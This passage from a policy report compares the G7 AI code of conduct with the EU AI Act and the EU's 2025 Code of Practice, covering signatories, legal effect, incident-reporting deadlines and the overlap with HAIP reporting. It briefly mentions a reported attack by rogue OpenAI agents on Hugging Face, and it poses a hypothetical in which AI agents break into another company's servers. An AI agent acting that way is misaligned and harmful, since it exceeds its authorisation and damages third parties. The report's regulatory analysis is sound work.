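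Later that month European Council President António Costa called for global rules on AI and a central role for the UN in setting standards (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts*, 2026). Virkkunen then pledged at the RAID Conference to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite US resistance, according to POLITICO's account of her speech, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). She argued that regulation builds the trust that innovation depends on, mentioned talks in forums such as the G7, and said the EU would keep enforcing its own law. The EU has also backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

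The G7 code fits this position awkwardly. It needs no new regulator, which may be why it has survived Washington's change in attitude. In December 2025 the G7's digital ministers recorded their interest in continued use of the reporting framework, and American companies have kept filing reports. But Virkkunen is looking for a new agreement, which suggests she doesn't think the existing code is enough. The EU appears to regard the code as the part of an international system it can have now, while it works for something stronger.

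In November, after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, the EU renewed its push for a global pact. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a Financial Times report in which Virkkunen said Brussels was pursuing one through the G7, the G20 and the UN. She warned that safety incidents often cross borders and were likely to recur, citing an attack by rogue OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what they changed afterwards. Both companies had already published two HAIP reports, but the Commission requested this information under the AI Act.

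## How the 2025 Code of Practice relates to the G7 code

OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which matters far more to the Commission's enforcement than a HAIP report does. The code details how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The code came out on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the deadline in the Act.

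The Code of Practice has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers. The chapter on safety and security applies only to the few companies whose models carry what the Act calls systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable models. The G7 wrote its code for much the same companies, so this is the chapter to compare with it.

### What the drafters took from abroad

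Article 56(1) of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches". The article doesn't mention the Hiroshima AI Process or any other initiative. The duty is also weak, since the drafters could consider international work and then depart from it.

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) names the G7 code once, in its conclusion. There, the experts who chaired the drafting list it among the international approaches they had reviewed, along with the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at a British summit in November 2023, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of company promises. They do not say which measures came from which source. Elsewhere, the draft's examples of international approaches are standards or metrics from standard-setting organisations and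 from AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models. The drafting principles of the Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) repeat those examples and do not mention the G7 code.

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) mentions neither the G7 nor Hiroshima. It refers to "international approaches" only in an appendix, as one basis for the list of four risks that every signatory to the chapter must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The Commission's web page on the finished Code of Practice doesn't mention the Hiroshima process either.

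The likely reason for the omission is that by 2025 the drafters needed test methods, security measures and deadlines, and the G7 code contains hardly any. The two projects still had some contact. The AI Office invited public bodies from around the world as observers, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and one was the OECD, which was then preparing the HAIP reporting framework.

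### Did the G7 code inspire the AI Act?

In CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis of the first draft, Laura Caroli wrote that the AI Act itself "is inspired by" the G7 code. Caroli had worked on the Act for European Parliament negotiator Brando Benifei.

That claim cannot be true of the Act as a whole, which the Commission proposed two and a half years before the G7 code. It is also doubtful for the basic idea of regulating general-purpose models, because Parliament had voted for duties on foundation models before the G7 had drafted any principles. The claim can only be true of what the negotiators added later, mainly the rules on systemic risk.

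Recital 110, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, lists the systemic risks that "international approaches" have identified so far. The list closely follows the one in the G7 code and ends with the same unusual item, a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". Some of the other risks, such as models that copy themselves, were already in the White House commitments of July 2023, but the chain reaction was not, so the Act's negotiators almost certainly copied it from the G7 code.

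Although a recital creates no duties, Samwald and colleagues cite this one, together with Article 56(1), as a basis for their four mandatory risks. The G7 code therefore influenced the Code of Practice through the Act's preamble, even though the safety chapter's drafters never mention the G7 code.

### What the industry asked for

Some companies wanted a closer connection. *The AIA Code of Practice* (Padova and Thess, 2024), a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), recommended that the drafters align their text closely with international approaches "such as the G7 Code of Conduct" as far as the Act permitted, and cited Article 56(1) as explicit support. It argued that developers sell to customers worldwide and already face many overlapping guidelines, so a common basis would reduce legal uncertainty and help European companies expand abroad.

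This is a reasonable argument for using the G7 code's concepts, but a weaker one for matching its level of detail. The G7 code leaves so much open that a Code of Practice kept close to it would have added little to the Act. Padova and Thess called the Act's obligations "extremely vague" and accepted that a very general Code of Practice would be of little practical use, but warned that a very detailed one would soon be out of date.

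In response to requests for a clear list of systemic risks, the 2025 Code of Practice provides one that is shorter than the first draft's list of six. It puts automated AI research under loss of control and moves large-scale discrimination to a longer set of examples that companies draw on when looking for further risks. The second change makes it less similar to the G7 code, which lists harmful bias alongside weapons and hacking.

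The Code of Practice is far more detailed than the G7 code. Signatories must protect their model weights with measures designed to stop, among others, an outside group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. They must also bring in independent evaluators, which the G7 code only recommends. They are exempt from this requirement if the new model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified.

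On these points, a company that does what the Code of Practice requires will also be doing what the G7 code recommends. But it could not work out from the G7 code alone what the AI Office expects of it.

### Why only one of them has legal effect

Both codes are voluntary, but only the Code of Practice is backed by a law. Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind providers whether they sign or not, and signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code of Practice is adequate for this purpose. When inviting companies to sign, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they kept to the Code of Practice. Other providers have to prove compliance in their own way.

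Sources differ on what signing the Code of Practice achieves. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company that follows the Code of Practice complies with the Act. Samwald and colleagues are more cautious and state that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Caroli explains in her CSIS analysis that only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can create a formal presumption, although she expected the Code of Practice to have a similar effect.

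Like the G7 code, the Code of Practice is a stopgap. In the first draft, the chairs called it "a bridge until the adoption of harmonised EU standards", which do not exist yet for general-purpose models. The G7 code had to substitute for duties that had not yet been created, while the Code of Practice fills in the details of existing ones.

A developer gets no comparable benefit from following the G7 code. The developer can show the AI Office a test that it ran because of the code, and the test may be good evidence. But the AI Office will judge the test on its merits, regardless of the G7's recommendation. Commitments under the Code of Practice, by contrast, can even affect the size of a fine, because Article 101 of the Act requires the Commission to take them into account.

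### Who has signed

Unlike the G7 code, the Code of Practice comes with a form to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone with the authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, should sign it.

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported the first signatures on 1 August 2025. By September 2026 the Commission's list had shrunk to 21 companies, with no explanation. It includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and Aleph Alpha have also signed, although both had feared in 2023 that regulation would hold them back.

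xAI has signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. According to the FAQ, a company loses the benefit of the Code of Practice for any chapter it leaves out. Meta declined to sign, and no Chinese developer has signed. The Act still applies to these companies if they offer their models in the EU. A developer that ignores the G7 code has no equivalent legal duty, so a missing signature matters less under the Code of Practice than a missing report does under the HAIP framework.

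### Reporting a serious incident

The reporting of incidents shows how much the three texts differ in practice.

| | G7 code | Article 55 of the AI Act | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Incidents, with no fixed contents | Relevant information on serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Nine items, including the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and the root cause |
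| To whom | Other developers, governments, civil society and researchers, with no named office | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities |
| By when | No deadline | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Penalty | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply if the company has also breached Article 55 |

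Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that agents running on its newest model have broken into another company's servers. If it follows only the G7 code, it should document the incident, deal with the weakness and work towards sharing what it has learned, but it can decide whom to tell and when. It might describe its general approach to incidents in its next HAIP report, which could be months away.

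If a model carries systemic risk and is on the EU market, Article 55 requires its developer to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act does not set a deadline in days, so the developer and the regulator could disagree about whether a report made two weeks after an incident was late.

The Code of Practice specifies when signatories must report an incident and what they must include. After a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved, in this case by 6 March. The report must state when the breach happened, who suffered what harm, how events unfolded, which model was involved and what the company is doing in response. It should also recommend any steps the authorities should take. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks, the first by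 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, it must send a final report by 19 June, with an analysis of the root cause and any related patterns from its monitoring. Samwald and colleagues add that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. These periods match those that Article 73 of the Act sets for high-risk systems, so they appear to come from EU law rather than any international text. The first draft set no deadlines and left open what should count as a serious incident.

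AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* says the system gives regulators "real-time visibility". That is an overstatement, since reports can arrive 15 days later, but the system still gives regulators far more visibility than the G7 code does.

Missing the five-day deadline would be strong evidence of undue delay, but it would not automatically lead to a fine, because the Commission can only punish a breach of the Act. The Commission has been able to impose fines for new models since August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027 (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

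### How much of the work overlaps

*Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026), an article on the OECD's website, gives the best available estimate of how much duplicate work a company can avoid when it reports under both systems. It reports a June 2026 mapping by the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation that Ségerie has led. CeSIA compared the questions in version 2.0 of the HAIP questionnaire with the requirements of the AI Act and the Code of Practice, and graded how closely they aligned. It found that EU rules cover the subject of 80% of the questions and that "58% of these" align strongly or partly.

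The 58% is a share of the 80%, so about 46% of all the questions align strongly or partly with EU rules. Another 34% concern subjects that EU rules cover, but without even partial alignment, and 20% have no counterpart in EU rules. Ségerie and Salter call the overlap substantial, which is fair as a description of the subjects covered. But on more than half of the questions, a company cannot expect its EU paperwork to match what the OECD asks.

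Even the 46% figure should be read with care. It combines strong and partial alignment, and the threshold for partial alignment is a matter of judgement. It also gives every question the same weight, although describing a policy takes much less work than documenting a series of tests. Above all, it measures the share of HAIP questions that EU rules cover, and the share of EU duties that a HAIP report covers could be much lower.

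The 20% without a counterpart probably includes questions on the G7's broader aims, such as using AI to address climate change. Much of the detail in the Code of Practice goes beyond what a HAIP report requires. For example, signatories must give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety framework, and their report on each model must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation.

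The Code of Practice's publication requirements also became weaker during drafting. The first draft would have required signatories to publish their safety frameworks and model reports, with sensitive passages removed. The final version requires them to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. That change made the G7's public reporting a more useful addition to the EU system.

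Companies cannot use a report written for one system to satisfy the other. The OECD disclaims any equivalence with other frameworks, and the Code of Practice has no provision for submitting a HAIP report in place of the required documents. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, but the G7 code is not a technical standard. Companies can still reuse the underlying evidence. Ségerie and Salter mainly describe using EU compliance work for HAIP, which is easier than the reverse. A company with a full file for the AI Office can remove the confidential material and summarise the rest for the public, but a company that starts from a HAIP report would still have to do most of the testing and documentation.
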